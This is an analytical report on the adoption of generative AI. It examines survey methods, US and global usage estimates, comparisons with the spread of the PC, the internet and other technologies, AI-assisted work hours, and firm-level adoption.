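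Estimates also depend on who answers. Some polls use opt-in panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys online and may well be more comfortable with new technology than the average adult. Weighting by age and education doesn't necessarily correct for that. For Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2025), Blue Rose Research surveyed people online and weighted the results to represent registered voters. Before weighting, 3,382 of 5,660 respondents, or 60%, had used AI in the past week. Epoch AI's poll with Ipsos a few months later, which used a panel recruited from random addresses and represented all adults, found 50%. No repeated survey shows AI use falling by anything like ten points over that winter, so the gap probably reflects the different samples.

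Summaries can also misstate what a survey measured. In June 2025, a Census Bureau survey asked whether anyone in the household had used AI in the past two months. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* cites the survey to report that 57% of Americans had used AI tools. That figure would include adults who hadn't used AI themselves but lived with someone who had, such as a retired couple whose teenage grandson does homework with ChatGPT.

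Both Edison Research and Rainie and Anderson report that 65% of American adults used AI weekly in May 2026, up from 52%. But Rainie and Anderson date the 52% to early 2025 and Edison Research dates it to February 2026, so the 13-point rise took more than a year in one series and three months in the other. The May figure is therefore better supported than either estimate of how quickly use grew.

### What the new questions do to the trends

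Pew and Epoch AI both changed their survey questions in 2026, which distorts their trends in opposite directions. Pew probably understates the growth in chatbot use since 2024 because of its new wording.

Epoch AI changed its scale for days of use in October 2026, so comparing that wave with those from March and August would exaggerate the growth in frequent use. The October wave, a poll of 2,015 adults, was the first in a monthly series. Epoch AI notes that the scale now stops at "5 or more days," which puts an office worker who uses ChatGPT from Monday to Friday in the top group. Even if nobody's habits had changed since August, that group would be larger than the 19% who used AI at least six days a week, because it also includes everyone who uses AI on exactly five.

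The October poll also began by defining an AI service as a consumer product such as ChatGPT or Gemini. This may stop some people from counting search summaries, which would lower the overall share of users. So the new wording could make AI use look less widespread but more frequent. Epoch AI plans to keep the core questions the same, so its monthly trend effectively starts in October.

The earlier jump from 8% to 19% is harder to dismiss. Both figures use the six-day cutoff, and the difference is far larger than the sampling error in polls of this size, though this compares only two polls. If the increase is real, the number of Americans who use AI nearly every day more than doubled in about five months. The overall share using AI can't have grown nearly as much in proportion, because it started at half.

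### Who is missing

In the Pew survey, chatbot use differed more by age than by anything else. Among adults under 30, 66% used chatbots, as did 61% of those aged 30 to 49. Given the size of each age group, people over 50 make up roughly three in five of the adults who don't use chatbots. Upper-income adults were also more likely to use them than lower-income adults (66% versus 41%).

The age pattern is slightly different for daily use. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) reports that 31% of adults under 30 use chatbots daily, compared with 34% of those aged 30 to 49, 19% of those aged 50 to 64 and 7% of those 65 and over. People in their thirties and forties are no longer behind the young, perhaps because more of them have jobs in which a chatbot is useful. Men and women are now about equally likely to use chatbots at all, but 27% of men use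 them daily, compared with 20% of women.

In NORC's surveys, personal use rose in every age group over 2025, apart from a drop from 70% to 65% among people aged 30 to 44 between August and November. That drop could easily be due to chance, since a typical age group had fewer than 300 people, and Pew found steep growth among people in their thirties and forties. None of these surveys includes children, so they miss some frequent users as well as many non-users.

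### The rest of the world

No survey covers the whole world with the same question, so the broadest estimates come from Microsoft. It records how many people use generative AI on devices it collects data from, then adjusts for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used generative AI in early 2026, up from 15.1% in the first half of 2025.

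The United Arab Emirates leads with 70.1%, followed by Singapore with 63.4%. Several European countries are well ahead of the United States, including Norway (48.6%), France (47.8%) and the United Kingdom (42.2%). The United States ranks 21st with 31.3%, about level with Germany and Italy, even though American companies make the most popular chatbots.

These levels are probably too low. Pew's figure for people aged 18 to 64 in the United States is about 56%, nearly twice Microsoft's. Some of those people don't use a chatbot in every three-month period, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. There is a similar discrepancy in South Korea, where Microsoft's growth figures imply that about 26% of working-age people used generative AI in the first half of 2025. Suh and Oh found in May and June that 37.4% of workers had used it in the previous week alone, though workers are not the whole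 working-age population.

One reason may be that Microsoft counts only selected websites and apps, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) explains, and leaves out AI features inside other software. The undercount may well be larger in countries where people mostly use chatbots on their phones, which could distort the ranking. Microsoft's figures alone are therefore not enough to conclude that the French use AI 50% more than Americans.

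Changes within a country are more trustworthy because the method stays the same. South Korea's share rose from 30.7% in the second half of 2025 to 37.1% in early 2026, the largest gain among the 25 leading countries. Microsoft attributes growth across Asia partly to models that work better in local languages, and notes that ChatGPT use in South Korea surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better at Korean. This explanation is plausible, and it means some non-users may have been waiting for a product that worked properly in their language.

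Microsoft also emphasizes a widening gap between richer and poorer countries. In early 2026, 27.5% of working-age people used generative AI in the countries it groups as the Global North, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. The gap had grown from 9.8 to 12.1 percentage points in less than a year, mainly because the North started from a higher level. Use grew at similar rates over that period, by about 20% in the North and 18% in the South, so the North's rate is still a little under twice the South's.

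Much of the gap also comes from differences in internet access. About 90% of people in the North are online, compared with 66% in the South. Dividing Microsoft's shares by these figures gives a rough usage rate among internet users of 31% in the North and 23% in the South.

Our World in Data notes that the data have limited coverage in Russia, Iran and parts of China, and that some countries are assigned a regional average. Iran still appears on Microsoft's list of the fastest-growing countries, with a rise of 31% since the first half of 2025. China has nearly a fifth of the world's working-age people and its own popular chatbots, so an error there would noticeably change the world total.

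Microsoft's figure of 17.8% of people aged 15 to 64 amounts to about 950 million users across all the generative AI products it tracks. Half a year later, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users of its own. Growth over those months, users outside that age range and duplicate accounts could explain part of the difference, and Microsoft's apparent undercount could explain the rest.

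## Have chatbots spread faster than earlier technologies?

By the most common measure, chatbots have spread faster than the internet and the personal computer did. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, about 45% of American adults under 65 used generative AI. The internet took about five years to reach 40% of Americans, and the personal computer took about twelve. But most of generative AI's lead over the computer comes from use outside work. At least one app has also gained users faster than ChatGPT did.

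The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025), a trade group for technology companies, goes further and calls generative AI the "most rapidly adopted general-purpose technology in history." A general-purpose technology is one that many industries put to many uses, like electricity or the computer. Good records exist for only a few such technologies, and most of those records are American.

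### How long earlier technologies took

Electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of American households, and the telephone took about six, according to Epoch AI. Both needed a wire to every house. Many families also gave up their telephones during the Great Depression.

Radio and television needed no new wires, and they spread faster. About 40% of homes had a radio in the 1930 census, ten years after the first commercial station went on the air, and more than 80% had one in the 1940 census. Commercial television began in 1941, but the war stopped production of sets. Only about one home in ten had a television in 1950, and about two in three had one by 1955.

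| Technology | Counted from | What is counted | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | First homes | US households | About 60 years to 70% |
| Electricity | First homes | US households | About 40 years to 70% |
| Radio | 1920 | US households | 10 years to 40%, 20 years to over 80% |
| Television | 1941 | US households | 9 years to about 10%, 14 years to about 65% |
| Personal computer | 1981 | Users aged 18 to 64 | 3 years to 20%, 12 years to 40%, 22 years to 70% |
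| Internet | 1995 | Users of all ages | 2 years to 20%, 5 years to 40%, 7 years to 60% |
| Smartphone | 2007 | Adult owners | 4 years to 35% |
| Generative AI | 2022 | Users aged 18 to 64 | 2 years to 45%, under 3 years to 55% |

The rows measure different things, so small differences between them mean little. A household counts as an adopter if one person in it has a telephone, so the older technologies appear to have spread a bit faster than they would in a survey of individuals.

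Economists have longer records for whole countries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. Statistics seldom show when a country first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how its use later grew. In their model, use grows quickly at first and then more slowly, so a country where use is still growing quickly must have started recently.

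The lags varied widely. In a 2008 draft of the same paper, Comin and Hobijn reported an average of 47 years and a standard deviation of 39 years. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variance, and differences between countries for 18%. Newer technologies had shorter lags throughout the two centuries, so the acceleration began long before computers.

Comin and Mestieri later found, in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2018), that adoption lags had fallen faster in poor countries than in rich ones. The two groups were therefore converging in when they got a technology, but diverging in how intensively they used it. The lag at the 90th percentile of their estimates was ten times the lag at the 10th percentile, and for intensity of use the difference was eightfold.

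*How do new technologies diffuse* extends this work to recent digital and energy technologies. It finds that the average adoption lag fell from 50 years in the period before 1950 to 15 years in the period after 2000. Some of that fall is probably due to timing, because nobody can yet observe a 40-year lag for something invented in 2005. The paper also finds that developing economies still use technologies only 53% as intensively as advanced ones, though this gap has begun to close for the newest technologies.

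Chatbots also look fast on this measure. OpenAI released ChatGPT in much of the world at once, about five years after Google researchers described the transformer. That lag is about a third of the recent average, but it shows how soon people could start using the technology, not how many did.

### The comparison with the PC and the internet

The most careful comparison with particular technologies is Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, published in *Management Science*. Its data come from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 modelled on the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of the labor market. In 1984 the government began asking people whether they directly used a computer for their job and whether they used one at home. In 2024 the economists asked about generative AI in almost the same words.

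They received 5,014 responses in August 2024 and 5,329 in November. The respondents came from a commercial panel of about 15 million people, which is not a random sample of the population. Too few respondents were under 25, and too few had ended their education at high school, so the economists weighted the answers to match the government survey on age, education, income, occupation and many other characteristics. As with any opt-in panel, some bias toward people comfortable with technology may remain.

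That bias would have to be very large to change the result. In Pew's randomly recruited panel, which includes retired people, 33% had used a chatbot by August 2024, still well above the 20% that the PC had reached after three years and the internet after two.

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* measures each technology's adoption from its first mass-market product. For the PC, that is the IBM PC of August 1981, the first computer to sell more than a million units. The internet's starting date is April 1995, when the National Science Foundation shut down its own network and allowed commercial traffic. Generative AI's is the release of ChatGPT. These dates are reasonable, although the economists chose them partly by asking ChatGPT, according to a footnote in the paper's February 2025 draft.

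Measured that way, the PC had reached 20% of adults under 65 by 1984, the earliest year with data. Generative AI had reached 44.6% by August 2024 and 46.3% by November. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reported 54.6% the following year.

The internet figure is the weakest part of the comparison. The government survey first measured internet use at any location in 2001, six years after the starting date. The earlier figures come from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, which estimates access partly from subscriber counts provided by regulators and service providers. The two series agree closely where they overlap, but the overlap doesn't include 1997, the year of the 20% figure.

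### Why the published figures are higher

Many articles give the 2024 adoption rate as 39%, a figure from earlier versions of the paper. The first draft covered only the August survey. The second added the November survey, and the published version corrected both.

| Version | Ages 18 to 64 using generative AI | Workers using it for their job | Pace at work compared with the PC |
|---|---|---|---|
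| September 2024 draft | 39.4% | 28.0% | Similar |
| February 2025 draft | 39.6% | 26.5% | As fast |
| Published version | 45% | 31–33% | Faster |

The correction came from an experiment in August 2025. Half of the respondents were first asked whether they had heard of generative AI, as all respondents had been in 2024, and those who said no skipped the remaining questions about it. The other half were asked right away whether they used it. In the first group 79.6% said they had heard of generative AI, compared with 88.4% in the second, and the first group also reported less use. Some people had probably guessed that saying no would shorten the survey. The economists used the difference to reweight the 2024 answers, which raised reported use by five or six percentage points.

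This makes the comparison fairer, because the 1984 question about computers didn't depend on a question about awareness. It assumes that the old wording had the same effect in 2024 as in 2025. Almost the same share of people said they had heard of generative AI under the old wording in both years, which supports that assumption. Even the uncorrected 39% is about twice the share that the PC or the internet had reached.

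The claim about work is less secure. An October 2025 revision already contained the corrected 45%, but still described work adoption as "as fast as" the PC's. The published version changed this to "faster than" without changing the main figures. The new wording seems right, because 25% of workers used a computer for their job in 1984, three years after the IBM PC appeared, while generative AI reached 31 to 33% in two years. The 25% also probably overstates PC use, because the question didn't specify a personal computer. Some of those workers must have used terminals connected to mainframes, which large offices had owned long before 1981.

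The workers who took up AI early were much like those who took up computers. In both cases, graduates were about twice as likely to be users as people without a degree, and workers over 50 lagged behind. But women were more likely than men to use computers at work in 1984, by 30% to 22%, because so many secretaries used them, while men were more likely to use AI in 2024. Apart from this difference, AI's early spread at work looks similar to the PC's, though slightly faster.

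Outside work, a far larger share of adults used generative AI in 2024 than used computers in 1984. About 5% used a computer at home, whereas 36% used generative AI outside their job in August and 39% in November.

### Moving the starting date

Generative AI is older than ChatGPT. If counted from GPT-3 in 2020, it took a little over four years to reach 45%. The internet took about five years to reach 40%, so most of generative AI's lead over the internet disappears, though the PC remains far behind.

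Counting from the transformer in 2017 adds another three years. By this measure the internet spread faster, because generative AI took about seven years to reach 45%, while the internet had reached 60% about seven years after 1995.

But the comparison now dates one technology from its invention and the other from its commercial opening. The first computers on ARPANET, the network that grew into the internet, exchanged messages in 1969. Counting from then, the internet took 28 years to reach 20%. The PC's start date could also move back, to 1977, when the Apple II and two other popular machines went on sale. The PC would then have taken seven years instead of three. Generative AI stays ahead as long as every technology is dated from the same kind of event.

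The 1995 date also gives the internet a small advantage, because some Americans were already online by then through universities and dial-up services.

One could date the technology much earlier, from the first language models, in which case its spread has taken decades. Epoch AI replies to this objection that models before about 2020 were much worse and less useful. That seems fair, since hardly anyone could have used them for what people now do with ChatGPT. An earlier date may also mean counting more users. Google's Logan Kilpatrick has suggested that transformers were already helping to run Google Search, with its billions of users, before the current wave of generative AI. If that counts as adoption, the transformer spread even faster than ChatGPT.

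### A free product on machines people already owned

ChatGPT was free to try, and nearly everyone who wanted to use it already had a device that could run it. In 1981, by contrast, a home computer was an expensive machine that stayed on a desk, and in 1995 going online required a modem and a contract with a service provider.

Comparing home and work gives a rough test of how much price mattered. Employers bought the computers people used at work, and there generative AI is only modestly ahead. At home, where people had to buy their own computer, it is ahead by a factor of seven or more. This difference would be hard to explain if price were unimportant. Price can't be the whole explanation, though, because most people in 1984 also had less use for a computer at home than at the office.

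Another test is to count only people who paid. Epoch AI cites reports that about 20 million of ChatGPT's 500 million users had a paid subscription in April 2025. If every subscriber had been an American adult, they would have made up less than 8% of American adults. If subscribers were spread across countries in the same way as website visits, the share would have been just over 1%. Home computer use in 1984, at about 5%, falls between these two figures. On this measure chatbots have no clear lead, although many people who use the free version might pay if they had to.

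The speed is real, and someone who wants to know how soon half the population will use a technology has no reason to subtract the effect of a low price. Price matters, though, when people treat fast adoption as evidence of value. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* makes this point about work, where similar adoption rates need not mean similar benefits. Someone who paid a month's wages for a computer must have expected a lot from it, while someone who opened a free website may only have been curious.

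A related objection is that chatbots spread over internet connections people already had. Electricity could spread only as power stations and lines were built, and the telephone only as exchanges were. Chatbots needed data centers, but in 2022 almost 97% of Americans aged 18 to 64 already lived in a household with internet access. Deming accepts that this matters. In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs*, the economist described computers and the internet as "base layers" and generative AI as, in a sense, a complementary innovation to the internet.

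Much of the forty years electricity took to spread went into building its network, while chatbots could use one that already existed. This is a good reason not to forecast the spread of chatbots from that of electricity. The next AI product will also have a network ready to use, so ChatGPT's speed is probably a better guide to how quickly that product could reach people than the speed of any technology that needed its own network.

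### Compared with other apps

The objections about price and infrastructure mostly don't apply to comparisons with other apps, most of which are also free and run on the same devices. Epoch AI notes that Instagram and Netflix took years longer than ChatGPT to reach 100 million users, based on a UBS estimate for ChatGPT. ChatGPT didn't even have a phone app until May 2023.

Epoch AI names two plausible exceptions, Pokémon Go and Threads. The Pokémon Go figure is debatable because it counts downloads, and some people download a game without playing it. Threads is a stronger exception. Meta launched it in July 2023 as a rival to Twitter, and 100 million people signed up within a week. Everyone who signed up had used it at least briefly that month, so counting sign-ups instead of monthly users makes little difference.

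People could join Threads with their existing Instagram accounts, which helped it grow. But discounting its record for that reason would also mean discounting ChatGPT's, since ChatGPT benefited from existing infrastructure too. If both records count, ChatGPT was probably the fastest-growing consumer app when UBS made its estimate in early 2023, and it held that record for about five months, until Threads took it.

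Comparing how quickly products reached 100 million users also favors newer ones, because more people are online. About two billion people were online when Instagram launched in 2010, and more than five billion were when ChatGPT passed 100 million users. That many users was about 5% of the online population in the first case and 2% in the second. ChatGPT reached the mark years faster than Instagram, and the larger online population explains only part of that lead.

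Smartphones are an intermediate case, because they could use existing mobile networks but cost hundreds of dollars. Four years after the first iPhone, 35% of American adults owned a smartphone, a share that generative AI use passed in two years.

### Was adoption speeding up anyway?

If each new technology spreads faster than the last, one can set a record just by following the trend. In Epoch AI's data on household technologies, the time to reach 70% of American households fell from about 40 years for a technology introduced in 1900 to about 17 years for one introduced in 2000. Extending the trend to 2022 gives about 12 years to reach half of the population and 13 to reach 70%. Generative AI reached more than half of adults under 65 in less than three years.

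In the same data, the time to reach the first 10% of households has not fallen. Epoch AI's fitted line for that stage slopes slightly upward, and it is flat when more technologies are included. Only the later part of diffusion, from a minority of homes to most of them, has sped up, so ChatGPT's early growth, where its lead is largest, can't be a continuation of that trend.

The trend's data end in 2005 and include only technologies that had reached 70% by then. A product launched in 1980 qualified only if it got there within 25 years, while one launched in 1900 had a century. This makes recent technologies look faster than they were. Epoch AI acknowledges this selection problem but says it doesn't change the conclusion much. Correcting it would probably strengthen the case that chatbots have spread faster, since a flatter trend would predict even slower adoption for a technology launched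 in 2022.

The choice of technologies matters more. Most of those in the data are household appliances and other consumer electronics, and the internet is missing because it hadn't reached 70% by 2005. The internet also spread faster than the trend, reaching 20% in two years when the trend predicts about eight years for the first 10%. A technology that people can use on equipment they already own will probably beat a trend based mostly on products they had to buy. Chatbots reached 10% and 30% about four times as fast as the trend predicts, but their spread is closer to twice as fast as the internet's. The internet took seven years to reach 60%, and generative AI reached 62% of adults under 65 in about three and a half.

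Chatbots also haven't yet beaten the trend at its final stage, which would require them to reach 70% by about 2035. They were only eight points short in May 2026, but the forecasts from Pew's data showed that the early figures can't rule out use levelling off below 70%.

### What is left of "fastest ever"

American adults started using generative AI faster than they started using the PC or the internet, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. This is true with or without the survey correction, and for any consistent choice of starting date that the records allow. It is probably true worldwide too. The internet reached about 16% of the world's population in 2005, ten years after it opened to commercial use. Microsoft estimated that generative AI had reached 17.8% of working-age people after little more than three years, and that estimate is probably too low.

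CCIA's version goes further than the evidence. Its report describes about three in five American adults "having used" generative AI as a record, but that includes people who tried it once, whereas the surveys of computers and the internet measured current use. "In history" also covers many technologies for which nobody surveyed individuals. The claim may well be true of general-purpose technologies, since the plausible rivals, such as electricity, spread far more slowly, but it isn't true of consumer products in general.

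Chatbots are spreading fast, but not exceptionally fast for a popular technology in the middle of its adoption curve. Bick and colleagues found that adoption of generative AI rose by 10 percentage points in the year to August 2025. The internet gained about eight points a year as it went from 20% to 60%. The share of American homes with a television rose by about 11 points a year between 1950 and 1955, although a set was a major purchase. Chatbots are unusual because they had almost no slow beginning, whereas television took nine years to reach a tenth of homes.

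All of these comparisons measure how many people use a technology, not how heavily they use it. In November 2024, 63% of the people who used generative AI for work spent less than an hour on it on the days they used it, according to the online appendix to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. The questions from 1984 don't show how long people spent at their computers, so it is quite possible that people used PCs more heavily when PCs were equally new. Heavy use may matter more for the economy than the number of users, as it did with electricity, which reached factories decades before it made them much more productive.

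## How much of people's work does AI assist?

Generative AI assisted 6.3% of American work hours in May 2026, although 39.2% of workers had used it for their job in the previous week. Both figures have grown since 2024. But assisted hours grew mostly because more people used AI, and the average user's assisted hours have barely changed.

### Counting hours instead of users

Bick, Blandin and Deming measure how much workers use generative AI by asking those in the Real-Time Population Survey how long they used it for their job in the past week. They divide the total time by the hours everyone worked, including people who didn't use it.

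In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming also ask AI users to estimate how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. The possible answers range from less than one hour to more than four, and non-users count as zero.

| Share of US workers or work hours | Late 2024 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 31.0% | 45.2% | 40.5% |
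| Workers who used it for their job last week | 28.2% | 39.2% | |
| Work hours assisted | 4.1% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| Work hours saved | 1.4% | 2.2% | 2.1% |

The 28.2% figure is from August 2024, and the other figures in that column are from November. The FRED Blog gives 1.6% as the starting figure for time saved, but that value is from early 2025.

In May, users estimated that they saved about 20 minutes for every hour they spent with AI. Averaged over all workers, the savings were a little over 50 minutes in a 40-hour week. These numbers are rough because each person has to imagine how the week would have gone without AI. Saved time also increases output only if people use it to do more work.

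A typical worker who uses AI gets help from it for five or six hours of a full-time week, about the same as in 2024. This estimate comes from dividing the share of work hours that AI assists by the share of workers who use it, which gives 13% in November 2024, 14% in May 2026 and 13% in August. Equitable Growth also reports flat weekly hours among people who use AI for work. The table therefore gives little support for the FRED Blog's conclusion that existing users are "leaning on it more heavily." Some existing users could still be using AI more, since newcomers probably start with light use and pull the average down.

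The share of workers using AI for their job fell by almost five percentage points in the three months to August, back to its level of November 2025, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. With roughly 3,500 workers in each survey, the fall is probably too large to be sampling error alone. A summer lull doesn't explain it well either, because use rose between May and August of 2025. Harvard's website gives no reason for the fall.

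Other surveys don't show a drop. Gallup's own workplace surveys, reported in *Artificial Intelligence*, show use at work still rising in August 2026, and Edelman found that near-daily use among all adults had more than doubled since March. The drop may come from a change in who answered the survey that showed it, but we would need at least another quarter of data to tell.

### Ten tasks per worker

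An average of 5 or 6% could mean that AI helps with a little of everyone's work or a lot of a few people's. Bick, Blandin, Deming and Tyler Schumacher examined this in their September 2026 Equitable Growth working paper.

A US government database called O*NET breaks the country's jobs into 2,040 detailed activities, too many to ask each worker about. The economists therefore asked for each worker's occupation, then showed the worker the ten activities with the highest O*NET importance scores for that occupation. Workers picked the activities they do, 4.7 on average, and then the ones for which they regularly use generative AI. About 13,900 workers answered in four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026.

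In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI, but the share exceeded 70% in only about one in six occupations. Adoption was much lower for individual tasks. It exceeded 20% for two in five tasks, 50% for fewer than 3% of tasks, and 70% for none. The task with the highest rate was reading documents to gather technical information, where 61% of the people who did it used AI.

An occupation can have a higher rate of AI use than any of its tasks, because a worker who uses AI for just one task counts as a user. Suppose everyone in an occupation does five tasks, and 30% use AI for each. If the same people use it for everything, the occupation's rate is 30%. If using AI for one task makes a worker no more or less likely to use it for the others, the rate is 83%. So when 79% of software developers say they use AI for work, that doesn't mean AI helps with 79% of what they do.

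The occupations that use AI most are mostly in computing, management and finance, while those that use it least include cleaners, fast food workers and receptionists. For ten tasks, including driving trucks and collecting specimens from patients, nobody reported using AI. Some of those zeros may be due to chance, because a task needed only 20 responses to be included. Small samples may also explain a few surprisingly high figures, such as the 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers who reported using AI for their job.

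Before there were data on actual AI use, researchers tried to predict it by scoring how much AI could help with each job. The best of these "exposure scores" account for about half of the differences in AI use between occupations, and they are least accurate for office jobs. Based on one set of scores, 54% of receptionists and 61% of medical secretaries would be expected to use AI, but the actual figures were 8% and 17%.

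Medical secretaries write letters and fill in forms, which language models handle well, but they also work with confidential records. Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules, compliance requirements and fixed procedures slow the adoption of AI among such workers, and that people with more freedom in how they do their jobs adopt it sooner. They didn't test this directly. If they are right, better models alone won't raise AI use in these jobs to the predicted level.

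### Does one use lead to another?

People who do the same task differ greatly in whether they use AI for it. The task explains only 11% of the variation in use. Adding age, sex, race and education raises that to 13%, while allowing for each person's general tendency to use AI raises it to 44%. Even among people whose work is very similar, some use AI for many things and others don't use it at all.

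Bick and colleagues think learning is part of the reason. People have to spend time finding out what a chatbot is good at, how to phrase a request and when to distrust the answer. Once they have done that for one task with an obvious benefit, trying it on the next task takes less effort. If they are right, depth should keep growing for years after people first adopt AI, even if the technology stops improving.

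Current users who were already using AI six months earlier use it for 0.4 more tasks than comparable newer users. The difference is small, and the early users may just have been keener from the start.

To get around this problem, the economists looked at what else each person's job involves. Suppose two office workers both write letters, but one also analyzes data, for which many people use AI, and the other greets visitors, for which hardly anyone uses it. If learning carries over between tasks, the first should be more likely to use AI for letters too. To rule out personal enthusiasm, the economists predicted each worker's use in other tasks from reports by other people who do those tasks. A 10-point rise in use across a worker's other tasks went with a 5- to 7-point rise for the task in question.

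The same method suggests that using AI at work makes people about 50 percentage points more likely to use it at home, with a margin of error of roughly 25 points either way.

This is decent evidence that use spreads from task to task, but weaker evidence that learning is the cause. An employer whose staff analyze a lot of data may be more likely to buy them all a subscription, which would give an analyst who also writes letters better access to AI, whatever they have learned. The method also assumes that, within a broad group of occupations, eager users don't end up in jobs with more tasks suited to AI. The economists also compared people within narrower occupations, but those people's tasks were too similar for the test to work well.

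The flat hours per user also don't support the learning explanation. If people use AI more as they gain experience, average hours should eventually rise as newcomers become a smaller share of users.

### How many firms use AI

The Census Bureau surveys American businesses about AI every two weeks. The share that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 3.7% in September 2023, when the question first appeared, to about 10% by late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). But the question covered only AI used to produce goods or services. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization, gives the example of a business that has automated only its customer service. Such a business uses AI, but arguably not to produce goods or services.

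The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that in November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in "any of its business functions." The share then jumped to about 18%. A chart that joins the two series would show adoption nearly doubling within weeks because the question changed.

Growth since then is easier to trust. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share at 17% to 20% from December to early May. It had reached 24.6% by late September, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, so adoption among firms seems to have sped up a little over the summer.

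Larger firms are more likely to use AI, so the firms that use it account for a larger share of employees than of firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charts the Bureau's figures up to October, which show that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and those firms had 32% of the employees.

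Even if all of those employees had used AI, they would not account for the 41% of workers who used it at about that time. The populations differ somewhat, since many people work for governments or for themselves, but the gap is consistent with some workers using chatbots on their own initiative.

The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, but its data cover only customers of Ramp, the corporate card company. Ramp's index leaves out free accounts and purchases through other banks, so it should be lower than the Census figure. But it is twice as high, which suggests that Ramp's customers are far more interested in new software than the average American business. The index is useful for spotting changes in spending quickly, but not for estimating how many firms use AI.

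*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of their firms used AI. But the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years, although they expected some effect in the next three. According to Tabarrok, 95.7% of businesses told the Census Bureau that AI had not affected their total employment over six months, and the rest were divided almost evenly between increases and decreases.

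### More frequent use at work

Since 2023, Gallup has asked employees how often they use AI at work, so its series is longer than the Real-Time Population Survey's. Gallup recruits its panel at random, and recent waves have included about 23,000 employees. The 2023 figures below are from The Decoder, and the 2025 figures are from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*.

| Gallup survey | At least a few times a year | At least a few times a week | Daily |
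|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 21% | 11% | 4% |
| Spring 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| August 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| February 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

Daily use of AI at work has quadrupled, while occasional use has grown two and a half times. The share of employees who use AI at work, but less than a few times a week, has stayed at 21 or 22% since spring 2025. All of the growth since then has come from frequent users, presumably because occasional users became frequent ones about as fast as new people started.

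This looks like deepening use, which is hard to reconcile with flat hours per user. Both could be true if many people now use a chatbot every day but only for a few minutes. The measures also differ in scope, since Gallup asks about AI in general, not only chatbots.

Employers have changed less than their staff. Gallup found that 49% of employees in August said their organization had integrated AI, up from 41% in February, but only 26% said it had communicated a clear plan for doing so. (Gallup's page also calls the 49% a share of organizations, but it is a share of employees.) In May, 65% of employees at organizations that use AI said it had helped their productivity, while 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there.

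### Inside companies that pay for ChatGPT

Company records don't depend on people's memories. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied organizations with ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot that OpenAI sells to large employers. All the researchers either work for OpenAI or did the study as its paid contractors.

Organizations' use of ChatGPT, measured by the amount of text it produced, grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organizations that had already signed up by June 2025, it grew about fourfold. For each unit of text produced at the start, existing customers added about three units and new customers added about three more, so about half of the growth came from existing customers.

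A fourfold rise in nine months is far larger than any in the surveys. Some of it must come from employers giving access to more staff. Newer models may also write longer answers, which would increase the amount of text even if nobody used ChatGPT for more of their work. These companies are also unusually large. Among US public companies, the median adopter had revenue of about $2.3 billion, compared with $210 million for the median non-adopter. The result shows that use can deepen quickly at some large employers, but it doesn't show by how many hours.

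Use began growing faster in early 2026 at all of these organizations, whether they had adopted ChatGPT recently or two years before. If experience had caused the acceleration, it should have come at a different time for each group. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that something affected all customers at once. Better models are an obvious possible cause. If they are the cause, how deeply organizations use AI depends on the technology at least as much as on learning.

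### Why depth trails breadth

Economists have seen this gap before. The historian Paul David described the best-known case in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when people wondered why computers had done so little for productivity.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling. Belts ran from the shaft down to the machines, which had to stand where the belts could reach them. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many replaced the steam engine but kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in lighter single-story buildings, and stop one without stopping the others.

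But this usually required a new factory, and owners whose old factories still worked had little reason to build one. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took about two more decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s, some forty years after the first central power stations opened.

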